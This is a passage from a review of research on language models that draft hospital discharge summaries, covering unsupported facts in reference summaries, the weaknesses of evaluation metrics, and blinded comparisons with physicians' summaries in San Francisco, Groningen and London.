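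When a discharge summary contains facts missing from the inpatient records, the physician probably had another source for them. In *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* (Ando, Okumura and colleagues, 2022), a researcher and two medical professionals traced 772 short segments from 24 discharge summaries at five Japanese hospitals. They could not find 39% of the segments in the inpatient records. Of these missing segments, about 43% came from the patient's older records and 18% from referral documents. Another 11% came from no document, leaving the physician's memory or reasoning as the source. In the part about the hospital stay itself, 32% of segments were missing from the inpatient records, and about 30% of those came from no document. The overall share of missing segments ranged from 23% to 60% across the hospitals, so 24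 summaries give only a rough estimate of it.

MIMIC-III exaggerates the gap. It reliably contains notes from intensive care but not from ordinary wards, so a physician may have summarised a week on the ward from notes that the researchers did not have. The matching software can also miss synonyms. The 60% therefore describes how much of the reference a model could have learned from these notes, not how truthful physicians are, which researchers examined more directly in 2026. The reason for the gap makes no difference to training, however, because the model is penalised for failing to guess a missing fact whether the fact is true or false.

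### Rewriting the references before training

If unsupported facts in reference summaries cause fabrication, the same model should fabricate less after training on better references. The simplest way to get better references is to discard those with unsupported facts. This works for news, where one earlier filter removed only 1% of the examples in a large collection. It works less well for hospital summaries because so many contain unsupported facts, including 87% of those in the Japanese sample.

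Adams, Shing and colleagues kept all the references and rewrote their unsupported sentences, in six steps:

1. For each reference sentence, software found between one and five note sentences that were close to it in meaning and covered as many of its medical terms as possible.
2. The software classed the sentence as supported if all its medical terms had a match in the notes and its similarity to the selected note sentences was at least 0.75. A sentence saying that staff removed a chest tube "without complications" failed, because the notes recorded the removal but said nothing about complications. In all, 417,318 sentences passed and 595,300 failed.
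3. The researchers had no examples of an unsupported sentence paired with a good revision, so they made some by damaging the supported sentences. A program deleted part of each sentence and swapped some medical terms for related ones, and a model turned the result into a fluent but false sentence.
4. A second model, the reviser, received a damaged sentence with the matching note sentences and learned to restore the original. Training also made it less likely to produce the false versions. In some exercises the input was an unrelated sentence from the same summary, so that the reviser learned to ignore a hopeless sentence and summarise the notes instead.
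5. The reviser wrote ten versions of each unsupported sentence, some copying the notes more closely than others. Software kept the version closest in meaning to the notes. In a second variant, it also subtracted points for copying.
6. The researchers replaced the unsupported sentences with the revised ones and trained a new summarising model on the result.

The model was Longformer, which can read about 16,000 tokens. These were the results after training on different versions of the references:

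| References used for training | Medical terms in the output without a match in the notes | Output sentences that a separate model judged the notes to support | Supported reference terms that the output included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Poorly supported references removed | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced by copied note sentences | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
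| Revised | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Revised, with a penalty for copying | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Since the model was the same each time, the fall from 36.8% to 3.8% is good evidence that the references caused much of the fabrication. Removing the worst references halved the rate, but the model then included slightly fewer relevant facts. Revising the references improved both measures. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the software that decided which terms were unsupported in the references also scored the output.

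Only one clinician rated the summaries, scoring ten stays from 1 to 5. The average score for consistency with the notes was 1.5 for the model trained on the original references, 3.2 for the one trained without the poorly supported references and 3.5 for the one trained on revised references. In one case, the model trained on the original references invented four of its six sentences. These scores suggest that both remedies helped a great deal, but ten cases are too few to show that revision was better than removal. Revision lowered the coherence score from 3.5 to 2.7, probably because the reviser handled each sentence separately.

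Another weakness is that a test that only looks for matching terms cannot detect when those terms are used inaccurately. In the researchers' own example of a successful revision, the reviser removed the Robitussin and wrote that the patient had a cough and was on BiPAP, a breathing mask, when she arrived on the floor. Both terms are in the notes, so the new sentence counts as supported. But according to the notes, she had come off BiPAP before the transfer and said on arrival that she no longer needed it. The revision seems to have replaced an unsupported but probably true statement with an inaccurate one.

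Most developers now prompt a general model instead of training it on a hospital's old summaries, so it does not learn directly from the unsupported facts in them. The problem can return when developers fine-tune a model on physicians' summaries, which is one reason for later methods such as SPEER that keep large models' summaries faithful to the notes.

### How a lost "no" escapes the usual scores

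Throughout this period, researchers ranked systems mainly by how closely their output resembled the reference. Suppose that the reference and the draft contain these sentences:

> Reference: There was no evidence of bleeding after the procedure.
>
> Draft: There was evidence of bleeding after the procedure.

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, counts the words or sequences of words that a draft shares with a reference summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines the basic form of ROUGE as recall, the number of matches divided by the number of words or sequences in the reference. Many papers combine recall (R) with precision (P), the number of matches divided by the number of words or sequences in the draft, as F = 2PR/(P + R). All eight words in the draft match, so its precision is 1. The reference has nine words, so recall is 8/9 and F is 0.94. With pairs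 of words (ROUGE-2), F is 0.80. A correct paraphrase, "He did not bleed afterwards", shares no words with the reference and scores 0 on both measures.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures the share of the draft's sequences of one to four words that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the draft is shorter than the reference. The false sentence scores 0.68 and the correct paraphrase scores 0. In a full hospital course, the error would barely affect the score. If a draft of about 260 words matched its reference except for this one "no", its single-word ROUGE score would be 0.998.

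Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, addressed the problem with paraphrases. Their method uses the language model BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers, an embedding, that depends on the word's meaning and context. It then pairs each reference word with the most similar word in the draft and averages the similarities:

recall = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, êⱼ)

Here n is the number of words in the reference, eᵢ is the embedding of its i-th word, êⱼ is the embedding of the j-th word in the draft, and cos measures the similarity of two embeddings, reaching 1 when they point in the same direction. "Bleed" can now count as similar to "bleeding". In a test on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human judgements better than existing scores did. But in the bleeding example, eight of the nine reference words still have a nearly perfect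 match in the draft. The "no" is matched with the most similar word available, so the average hardly falls.

In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) review several experiments in which BERTScore and similar metrics gave high scores to negated sentences. In their own example, BLEURT-20, a related metric, gave 0.67 to a sentence that stated the opposite of the reference. They trained a new version on pairs of sentences with and without negation. On a set of translations with deliberate errors, its sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20. Its sensitivity to a replaced number was only 0.09, compared with 0.05, so a metric improved in this way could still give a high score to a summary with a wrong dose.

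Unsupported facts in the reference summaries also distort every score of this kind. A draft gains points for guessing the Robitussin and loses them for leaving it out, even though the notes don't mention it. An experiment in *What's in a Summary?* shows that text can also score well without being about the right stay. For each sentence of a reference summary, Adams and colleagues found the most similar sentence in other summaries from the collection. The resulting text had a single-word ROUGE score of 0.58, compared with 0.52 for the best-matching sentences from the patient's own notes, because the sentences from other summaries were in the right style.

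### Comparing automatic scores with clinicians' judgements

One solution is to compare the draft with the notes instead of the reference. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* tested whether such scores agree with clinicians. The researchers trained Longformer on about 82,000 Columbia admissions and had it summarise the stays of 29 patients from the hospital's HIV clinic, who tend to have several illnesses at once. They marked the diagnoses, treatments and actions in the 245 resulting sentences. Six clinicians then checked these items against 703 notes, which took about ten hours over four days.

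The clinicians found a mistake in 18% of the items. They classed 11% as incorrect, 4% as absent from the notes, and 3% as lacking an important detail. The last category doesn't cover all omissions, because clinicians could only mark items that appeared in the summary, and a complication left out entirely had no item to mark. Errors became more frequent towards the end of a summary. Some came from copying the notes accurately, such as when the model repeated a reassuring phrase from an earlier note although the patient was by then gravely ill.

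The researchers compared the share of faulty items in each sentence with several automatic scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score tracked the clinicians' error rate perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | How probable a summarising model finds the sentence, given the matching notes | 0.54 |
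| CTC | How many words a model classes as fake, after training on altered sentences | 0.51 |
| BERTScore | How similar the words are in meaning to those in the notes | 0.48 |
| Coverage | What share of the words also occurs in the notes | 0.46 |
| Entailment | Whether a model judges that the notes imply the sentence | 0.45 |
| Distilled score | The prediction of a model trained to reproduce the average of several scores | 0.56 |

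Even a correlation of 0.56 is modest, since the score then accounts for only about a third of the variation in the clinicians' error rate. The simple share of copied words did about as well as the entailment model, which suggests that the more elaborate scores were partly detecting copying too. The scores most closely related to copying also tended to agree best with the clinicians. Copying was a useful signal because Longformer copied heavily, more than physicians do, and its invented facts stood out as unfamiliar words. On the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the correlation for the standard BARTScore fell to 0.30, while versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43. A score that looks adequate on a model that copies could therefore fail on one that rewrites freely, as large language models often do.

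All the scores were worst at detecting missing details. The share of copied words had a correlation of 0.39 with items absent from the notes, 0.25 with incorrect items and only 0.02 with items that lacked a detail. The scores' average correlation fell from 0.46 when the comparison text was only one or two closely matching note sentences to 0.09 when it was as much of the full notes as they could process. But a short extract can mislead, because it may seem to confirm an outdated laboratory value that later notes correct.

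The study covered one model and a small group of patients at one hospital, so the exact ranking of the scores may not hold elsewhere. Researchers have since turned to LLM judges, language models prompted to decide whether the notes support each statement. It is still difficult to choose which notes to compare when using these judges.

### Summaries for neurology patients

By 2023, a system of this older type could produce summaries that physicians often found acceptable. Researchers at an academic medical centre trained BERT and BART models on patient records from its neurology unit. To reduce factual errors, they also restricted the words the models could generate. Two board-certified physicians, who did not know how each summary had been written, judged that 62% of the automatic ones met the standard of care.

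The ROUGE-2 score was 13.76 out of 100, so most word pairs did not match the physicians' text, even though most of the summaries were acceptable. The other 38% fell short of the standard, which is far too many for use without careful editing. A pass rate is easier to interpret than an overlap score, but it does not distinguish an invented diagnosis from an omitted one or show how much harm either could do. Large language models have since replaced these small trained systems. The prospective evaluation of one language-model tool, *MedAgentBrief*, used physicians' reports of potential harm as a main outcome.

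## 2023 to 2024: adapting large language models to stay faithful

Developers can adapt a large language model to write hospital courses by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as 2,000 patients' notes paired with the hospital courses their physicians wrote. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts guidance in its input, such as "Summarise this stay by problem", sometimes followed by one or more finished summaries to imitate. In 2023 and 2024 researchers tried both, mostly with Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the studies' error rates are out of date, but their comparisons between methods are still informative.

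### Removing fabrications from the examples by hand

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested whether a small number of carefully cleaned examples would stop language models from learning the unsupported facts in physicians' summaries. Their models turned a finished hospital course of at most 4,000 characters into a plain-language summary for the patient, which is an easier task than writing a hospital course from a whole record.

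Two sixth-year medical students checked 100 doctor-written patient summaries from MIMIC-IV. They marked 286 statements that were unsupported by the hospital course or, in a few cases, contradicted it. This took each of them 30 hours, plus six hours to settle disagreements. Many of the statements were probably true, since the doctors could draw on information from outside the hospital course. The researchers then removed or replaced the marked statements. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on all 100 summaries and put five in GPT-4's prompt, using either the original or the cleaned versions. They also tested GPT-4 without examples. The students checked the models' summaries for 20 new patients in shuffled order.

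| Model and examples | Fabrications per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, none | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Training Llama 2 on cleaned summaries reduced its fabrications by 40% but hardly changed the number of missing facts. In one test case, the model trained on the original summaries generated an instruction to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to a dose that the hospital course never mentioned. The model trained on cleaned summaries generated an instruction to continue the usual medicines. Both models wrongly produced instructions to take more antibiotics at home.

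The benefit for GPT-4 is less certain. Its 20 summaries contained 14 fabrications with the original examples and 8 with the cleaned ones, a difference that could easily be chance. With no examples, GPT-4 made 9 fabrications and missed the fewest key facts. The students' counts are also somewhat subjective, because both students independently found only 59% of the errors marked in the models' summaries.

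So for a strong model, leaving out the doctors' examples worked about as well as cleaning them. Some later work also leaves out examples. *OmitEHR* (2026), a project on detecting omissions, generates hospital courses by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only the patient's notes and a short instruction. Clean examples still matter for fine-tuning.

### Planning each sentence around selected facts

Cleaning the examples did nothing about omissions. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024), in *SPEER*, tried to reduce them by separating the choice of facts from the writing. They used about 167,000 admissions to Columbia's hospital between 2020 and 2023, and their method had five steps:

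1. Software found every problem, test and treatment in the notes and grouped the synonyms, such as "DM2" and "diabetes type 2". An average stay had 1,666 mentions in 473 groups.
2. The software labelled a group as salient if the physician's hospital course mentioned the same concept. Only 5.7% of groups qualified.
3. A small model learned from these labels to predict which concepts in a new patient's notes a physician would mention.
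4. Software put double curly brackets around each mention of the predicted concepts in the notes.
5. A larger language model, fine-tuned for the purpose, wrote the summary. Before each sentence it listed the bracketed terms it was going to use, and software deleted these lists at the end.

For Mr A, the fictional pneumonia patient, one list might contain "naproxen" and "acute kidney injury". The next sentence of the summary could then be "The team stopped naproxen because of the kidney injury." The lists also record which concepts the summary has already covered. This helps because some reference summaries contain more than 100 concepts.

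The researchers compared SPEER with the same models fine-tuned without guidance, and with versions that received the salient concepts as a plain list in the prompt. They used two models with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), Mistral and Zephyr. These are averages over three test sets of about 1,000 admissions each:

| Model | Guidance | Supported reference concepts that the output included | Medical terms in the output without a match in the notes |
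|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 33.9% | 12.6% |
| Mistral | List in the prompt | 40.1% | 15.1% |
| Mistral | SPEER | 43.0% | 7.8% |
| Zephyr | None | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Zephyr | List in the prompt | 41.5% | 13.2% |
| Zephyr | SPEER | 43.9% | 8.4% |

The plain list helped the models include more of the right concepts, but Mistral also produced more unsupported terms. Adams and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the list and paid too little attention to what the notes said about each item. Marking the terms in the notes themselves kept them next to their context. In a separate test with Zephyr on recent Columbia admissions, 14.7% of terms were unsupported with marking alone, and adding the sentence plans reduced this to 12.2%.

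Planning also lowered the ROUGE-1 score in that test, from 50.5 to 48.3. The planned summaries seemed to contain fewer of physicians' stock sentences, such as one saying that the patient understood the instructions.

SPEER's main weakness is its training signal, which counts a concept as salient only if the physician's summary mentioned it. Physicians often leave out pending results, so a model trained on their summaries would learn that a pending TB culture is usually not worth mentioning. The predictor also used how often the notes mentioned each concept, which is sensible on average but works poorly for a test that appears once.

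Adams and colleagues also used only automatic scores, which give little information about inaccuracies. Even with SPEER, the models included fewer than half of the supported concepts in the reference summaries. The researchers advise against using SPEER in hospitals without a thorough manual review of its mistakes.

Their predictor, with 279 million parameters, chose concepts better than the 7-billion-parameter models did when writing without guidance. This finding remains relevant, and later researchers have again treated salience as a separate problem, this time to audit finished drafts for omissions. The brackets and sentence plans are less common now that developers can prompt a general model directly, as in *OmitEHR*.

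### General models on the MIMIC-IV benchmark

Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization*, compared fine-tuning and prompting on a public dataset. They took 270,033 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, removed the hospital course from each, and used the rest as the input. This makes the task easier than it is on a ward, because the remaining text includes the discharge diagnosis and patient instructions, in which the physician has already summed up part of the stay.

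The researchers tested three open models (Clinical-T5-Large, FLAN-UL2 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2) and two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). They gave each model a minimal prompt, a fuller instruction, and a prompt with one example. They also fine-tuned the open models on 2,000 examples, with a method that compresses the model and trains only a small set of added numbers. Fine-tuned Llama 2 had the highest BLEU score and BERTScore overall. GPT-4 with one example was the best of the OpenAI models.

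Llama 2's scores fell as the input grew from under 1,024 tokens to between 2,048 and 4,096, even when its training examples were equally long, while GPT-4's stayed steady. Versions of Llama 2 trained only on short inputs did worse on long ones, and training on a mixture of lengths helped. But even the longest inputs tested were only about a third as long as the notes from an average stay in the older Columbia data.

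Five clinicians then rated three hospital courses for each of 30 patients: the physician's original, one from fine-tuned Llama 2 and one from GPT-4. They did not know which was which. The clinicians preferred GPT-4's for comprehensiveness, conciseness, correctness and fluency. All of GPT-4's ratings were at least 3 out of 5, compared with 47% of Llama 2's and 40% of the physicians'. The automatic scores had favoured Llama 2. Similarly, Hegselmann and colleagues found that a Longformer model trained on about 80,000 examples had the best ROUGE scores, but that the students rated GPT-4's summaries much higher.

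The physicians' low ratings warrant some caution. All 30 inputs were under 1,024 tokens, so the test left out the long stays that are hardest to summarise. Three of the five raters were radiologists, who are not the usual readers of discharge summaries. The raters also compared each hospital course with the rest of the discharge summary instead of the full record, so a true fact that the physician had taken from a progress note could look like a fabrication. GPT-4 did not have this disadvantage because it had seen the same text as the raters.

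Later researchers have kept prompting general models, but many have returned to using the source notes as input. Blinded comparisons with physicians are more informative when raters can check the notes the physician used.

### The "Discharge Me!" competition

*Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes "Discharge Me!", a competition in which 16 teams worked on the same 109,168 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. Each system had to write the hospital course and the instructions for the patient, and could use the rest of the discharge summary, scan reports and the emergency department's diagnoses.

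The organisers scored the systems on 250 hidden cases with eight automatic measures. BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and three versions of ROUGE measure similarity to a reference text. AlignScore uses a model to estimate whether one text supports another, and MEDCON compares medical concepts. The final score was the average of all eight over both sections. Six clinicians then rated the output of the top six teams from 1 to 5.

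The winning team, WisPerMed, ran several fine-tuned and prompted models on each case and chose between their drafts by length. It ranked the models and used the draft from the highest-ranked one that had produced between 100 and 180 words. If no draft was in that range, it used the shortest one above 70 words. The team had noticed that longer drafts often contained fabrications or repetition. The runner-up, from Yale, trained one model to write the hospital course and another to derive the patient instructions from it. The third-placed team found that PRIMERA, an older kind of model built for long inputs, did slightly better than fine-tuned language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

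The clinicians' overall ranking was the same as the automatic one, which might suggest that the automatic scores are a good substitute for clinical judgement. Their ratings of the hospital course alone show what the average concealed:

| Team | Automatic score, both sections | Completeness of the hospital course | Correctness of the hospital course |
|---|---|---|---|
| WisPerMed | 0.332 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
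| HarmonAI Lab at Yale | 0.300 | 3.52 | 2.59 |
| aehrc | 0.297 | 2.31 | 3.05 |
| EPFL-MAKE | 0.289 | 3.29 | 2.83 |
| UF-HOBI | 0.286 | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| de ehren | 0.284 | 2.28 | 2.99 |

Yale's hospital courses ranked second for completeness and last for correctness. Those from UF-HOBI, a team at the University of Florida, ranked second for correctness but left out much more. The two teams' automatic scores differ by only 0.014, so a hospital choosing between them could tell almost nothing from the scores about which kind of error to expect.

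The clinicians' ratings are also a weak guide to safety. The clinicians judged completeness against the physician's text, so a system wasn't marked down for omitting a pending result that the physician had also omitted. They considered possible effects on later care when rating correctness, but the average rating doesn't show how many drafts contained a dangerous error. The organisers also chose summaries of moderate length to keep the review manageable, which may have excluded the most complicated stays. Agreement between pairs of clinicians was mostly poor. In the overall comparison with the physicians' originals, even the winning system's hospital courses averaged only 2.44 out of 5.

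*e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024* (2024), the third-placed team's paper, acknowledges that nobody had yet studied whether its system helps clinicians in practice. Pilots on wards have since begun to address that question.

### Prompting with a clinical guideline

A prompt can also specify what a good summary should contain. Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Generation of Hospital Discharge Summaries Using Clinical Guidelines and LLMs*, turned guidance from Britain's Royal College of Physicians into a list of fields, each with a description. They gave GPT-4 Turbo this list, one example from the College's training material, and the physicians' notes from a hospital stay in MIMIC-III. This approach did not require hospitals' old summaries, which Ellershaw (2025), in *Integrating LLMs into NHS*, calls a "silver standard" at best.

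Eleven clinicians evaluated 53 of the resulting discharge summaries. According to Ellershaw's slides on the study, they classified each missing fact as safety-critical or minor, and added material as invented or merely irrelevant. This is more useful than one overall score because it counts dangerous omissions separately. However, the clinicians agreed on only 59.72% of their judgements, so any exact split between serious and minor errors would be unreliable.

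The researchers concluded that the model handled language well but made poor clinical judgements. One instruction was to "include results of investigations which the GP is likely to monitor". A doctor reading Mr A's notes would include his creatinine, because the family doctor has to recheck his kidneys before restarting ramipril. To follow the same instruction, the model has to work out what another doctor will do next, which the notes may not state. Adding a guideline to the prompt can therefore specify which facts to include, but the model may still omit them.

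Researchers still use templates of this kind. Goldsmith and others at Imperial College Healthcare used one to prompt GPT-4 in the London study of discharge summaries published in 2026.

### Shorter drafts invent less and omit more

Each extra statement in a draft could be wrong, so a developer can reduce fabrications by limiting the length or telling the model to include only what the notes clearly support. But this will also remove some true and important statements. For example, "Mr A had pneumonia, improved on antibiotics and went home on day 6" contains no fabrication but omits the kidney injury, atrial fibrillation and TB culture.

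Several systems from this period show the trade-off between completeness and accuracy. WisPerMed's length rule favoured short drafts because the long ones contained more fabrications. Yale's system had to write at least 200 tokens, and its hospital courses were fairly complete but often incorrect. UF-HOBI first extracted problems, tests and treatments and wrote only from those, which may have kept out some false statements along with much of the relevant detail. These systems differed in other ways, so the competition can't show how much of the contrast was due to length or caution. The SPEER experiment is a cleaner comparison because it tested the same underlying model with and without the list of concepts. With the list, Mistral wrote longer summaries that covered more of the reference but contained more unsupported terms.

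A better model or method can reduce both omissions and fabrications. Llama 2 trained on the original patient summaries made about 2.7 fabrications per 100 words, while GPT-4 without examples made about 0.3. GPT-4's summaries were also longer and omitted far fewer key facts. SPEER also improved both measures. An early version of *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, by Williams and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's summaries were shorter but had fewer omissions, inaccuracies and fabrications.

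A short draft is not necessarily incomplete. The trade-off between omissions and fabrications is strongest when a developer adjusts a given model to include fewer or more details. Reporting fabrications, important omissions and length together shows whether a new method is better or has only exchanged one error for the other. Omissions are still the more common problem in some recent systems. In a ward pilot reported by TechTarget, physicians flagged omissions in 25% of the drafts they rated and fabrications in 2%.

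### Whether fine-tuning still beats prompting

Fine-tuning can improve a small model. In *Harmonising the Clinical Melody*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3, Mistral and BioMistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to write hospital courses for the staff who assign diagnosis codes. They reported significant gains over the same models without fine-tuning. They left out the large commercial models because fine-tuning them would have meant uploading confidential records, so the study doesn't show whether a prompted GPT-4 would have done better.

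Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, included commercial models and found almost no benefit from fine-tuning. They trained Mistral and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on 20,357 admissions from MIMIC-III. Mistral's ROUGE-1 score rose from 21.6 to 22.3 out of 100, and Llama 2's fell slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 30.9 with one example in its prompt. A clinical expert also rated summaries of three admissions for completeness, correctness and conciseness. GPT-4 with one example received 3 out of 5 every time, while fine-tuned Mistral received mostly 2s and Llama 2 only 1s.

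This comparison relied on one expert and three admissions, which is very little evidence, and all the models were old by the time the paper appeared. The commercial models also received a detailed list of sections to fill in, while the small ones got a one-line instruction because of memory limits. Some of the commercial models' advantage may therefore come from the prompt.

Rodrigues and Lopes gave the models the notes from the stay, and their scores show that the competition's task was much easier. On the two sections used in "Discharge Me!", Gemini's ROUGE-1 score was about 11, compared with 45 for WisPerMed, which could draw on the rest of the discharge summary, although the datasets and training also differed. Rodrigues and Lopes also found that follow-up instructions and discharge medicines were among the hardest sections, probably because physicians often settle them only at discharge.

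The newer papers give no good reason to think that a fine-tuned small model beats a well-prompted large one at this task. But none of them compares fine-tuned and prompted versions of the same leading model, so they can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the model's size and age. Hospitals may still have practical reasons to fine-tune a small model, especially if they cannot let patient records leave their own computers. In Ellershaw's 2025 comparison, however, the local model could take in only about 1,000 tokens at a time, while the commercial one could take in 128,000. The notes of an average stay at Columbia would have been about twelve times the local model's limit, so its developers would again have had to select passages for it to summarise.

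## 2024 to 2026: blinded comparisons of model and physician summaries

Most studies from 2023 and 2024 compared one model or method with another. A hospital deciding whether to use model-written drafts also needs to know how they compare with the summaries its own doctors write. Researchers test this by showing clinicians a model's summary and a physician's without saying which is which, because readers who know a machine wrote a text may look harder for its faults or be more forgiving of them.

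In blinded comparisons of model and physician summaries, the model made more errors than the physicians in San Francisco, matched their total score in Groningen, and did clearly better in London. All three teams tested the model's drafts before any clinician had edited them.

### San Francisco: twice as many omissions

Researchers at UCSF randomly selected 100 stays of three to six days between 2019 and 2022 for *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The patients had been under the hospital medicine service throughout and left the hospital alive. The researchers also excluded stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes, because the version of GPT-4 they first planned to use could process only 32,000. They later switched to GPT-4 Turbo, which can process 128,000, but did not add stays with longer notes. Of the 145,501 hospital medicine stays in the database,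 6,189 met all the conditions.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each summary from the combined text of all the notes from the stay except those about the discharge. Fourteen hospitalists checked the model's and the physician's narratives against the same notes, with two working separately on each stay. They listed every inaccuracy, omission and fabrication and scored each for harm on the adapted AHRQ scale. Another reviewer merged the two lists so that an error found twice counted once. Three family doctors and five nursing-facility doctors, who regularly receive such summaries, joined the hospitalists in rating the overall quality of the texts.

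| Average per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Fabrications | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Harm score of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |

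The differences in fabrications and overall quality could easily be due to chance (P = .21 for quality), but the other differences are statistically significant. Omissions account for about four-fifths of the gap in errors. The reviewers did not clearly prefer either kind of narrative, although hospitalists, family doctors and nursing-facility doctors all found the model's narratives less comprehensive.

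The average harm score for a single error was almost the same, 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians. But the model made more errors, so its harm scores totalled about 393 over the 100 stays, compared with 244 for the physicians. This may be why the reviewers gave its narratives a higher overall harm score. Only one narrative, written by the model, scored 4 or more as a whole. Six of the model's individual errors and five of the physicians' also scored 4 or more, and all but one of the model's were omissions.

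### Groningen: the same total score but less trust

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test of Drafted Hospital Course at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. Epic supplies both this tool and the hospital's record system. The tool sends the patient's notes, problem list and a few other details to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epic keeps the exact prompt secret, but the company instructs the model to leave out routine details and to avoid inferences that the notes don't support. Laboratory results and scan findings reached the model only if someone had mentioned them in a note.

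Of the 1,065 patients who left the hospital during one week in April 2025, 300 had a finalised letter from a physician. The researchers could compare 292 of these letters with a model summary of the same stay. The pairs came from 16 departments, including surgery, neurology and paediatrics. Eight clinicians, four junior and four senior, rated the pairs without seeing the patients' records. Two of them rated each pair, scoring completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5 and saying whether they would trust each summary for routine use.

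The median completeness score was 4.5 for the model and 5 for the physicians, while the median conciseness score was 5 for the model and 4.5 for the physicians. Both had a median of 5 for correctness and a median total of 14 out of 15. With this total, a summary that loses a point for leaving out a complication can regain it by being short.

The question about trust showed a clearer difference:

| Who would trust the summary | Model | Physicians |
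|---|---|---|
| Both raters | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| One of the two | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
| Neither | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

At least one rater distrusted about one in seven of the model's summaries. Some of this distrust may have been a reaction to style. The researchers note that clinicians in their earlier work could usually tell which summaries came from a model, though they trusted model and physician summaries about equally.

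Twenty of the model's summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked information about the clinical course, nine about the management plan, seven about further diagnostic tests, and five each about the diagnosis, the treatment and the medicines. Most of these are central parts of a hospital course, and the tool's main purpose was to describe the clinical course. The prompt's instruction to leave out routine details may have contributed, but outsiders cannot test this because Epic has not published the prompt.

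The raters reported no fabrications. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the raters could not check the summaries against the records.

### London: fewer summaries that doctors would refuse to sign

The London researchers began with a small development study, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. Four resident doctors chose 52 varied stays they had worked on and helped data scientists write a prompt for GPT-4. The prompt asked for a clinical summary and a list of plans and requested actions. When a record was too long for the model, software split it into five overlapping parts, had the model remove repetition from each, and joined the results. The team had to change a content filter because it was blocking records it classed as violent.

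The researchers set aside nine hospital stays for the final test. The doctors would have signed three of the nine summaries unchanged and five with minor changes, and refused one. That is a success rate of 89%, but with so few cases the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 2% to 43%. The doctors had also helped design the prompt and had no physicians' summaries to rate alongside the model's. As the researchers acknowledge, the result shows only that the method is feasible.

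Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (2026), covering 1,294 stays from September 2022 to September 2023. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is smaller and cheaper than the model used in Groningen but from the same family. According to Imperial College London, half the stays had a model summary and half had the clinician's original, and 12 doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which were which. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the doctors compared the summaries with the full electronic records.

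On the main measure, doctors said they would sign 92% of the model's summaries with minor edits or none, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. The researchers had decided beforehand how much worse the model could do and still count as "non-inferior", and it easily met that standard. The doctors also rated its summaries higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, with adjusted differences of 19.4 to 29.1 percentage points, according to Yesil.

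Yesil also reports that 26.2% of the model's clinical summaries scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. Yesil does not define the levels of the scale, so a 3 in London may not mean "temporary harm", as it did in San Francisco.

More than a quarter of the model's clinical summaries scored 3 or more for harm, but doctors refused to sign or wanted major edits to only 8% of them. At least 18% must therefore have scored 3 or more for harm and still been acceptable with minor edits. A doctor can correct a dangerous dose in a few seconds, but the error can harm a patient if nobody notices it. Imperial College London warns that the model's summaries sometimes contained incorrect information and that doctors cannot accept them without review.

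### Results from smaller comparisons

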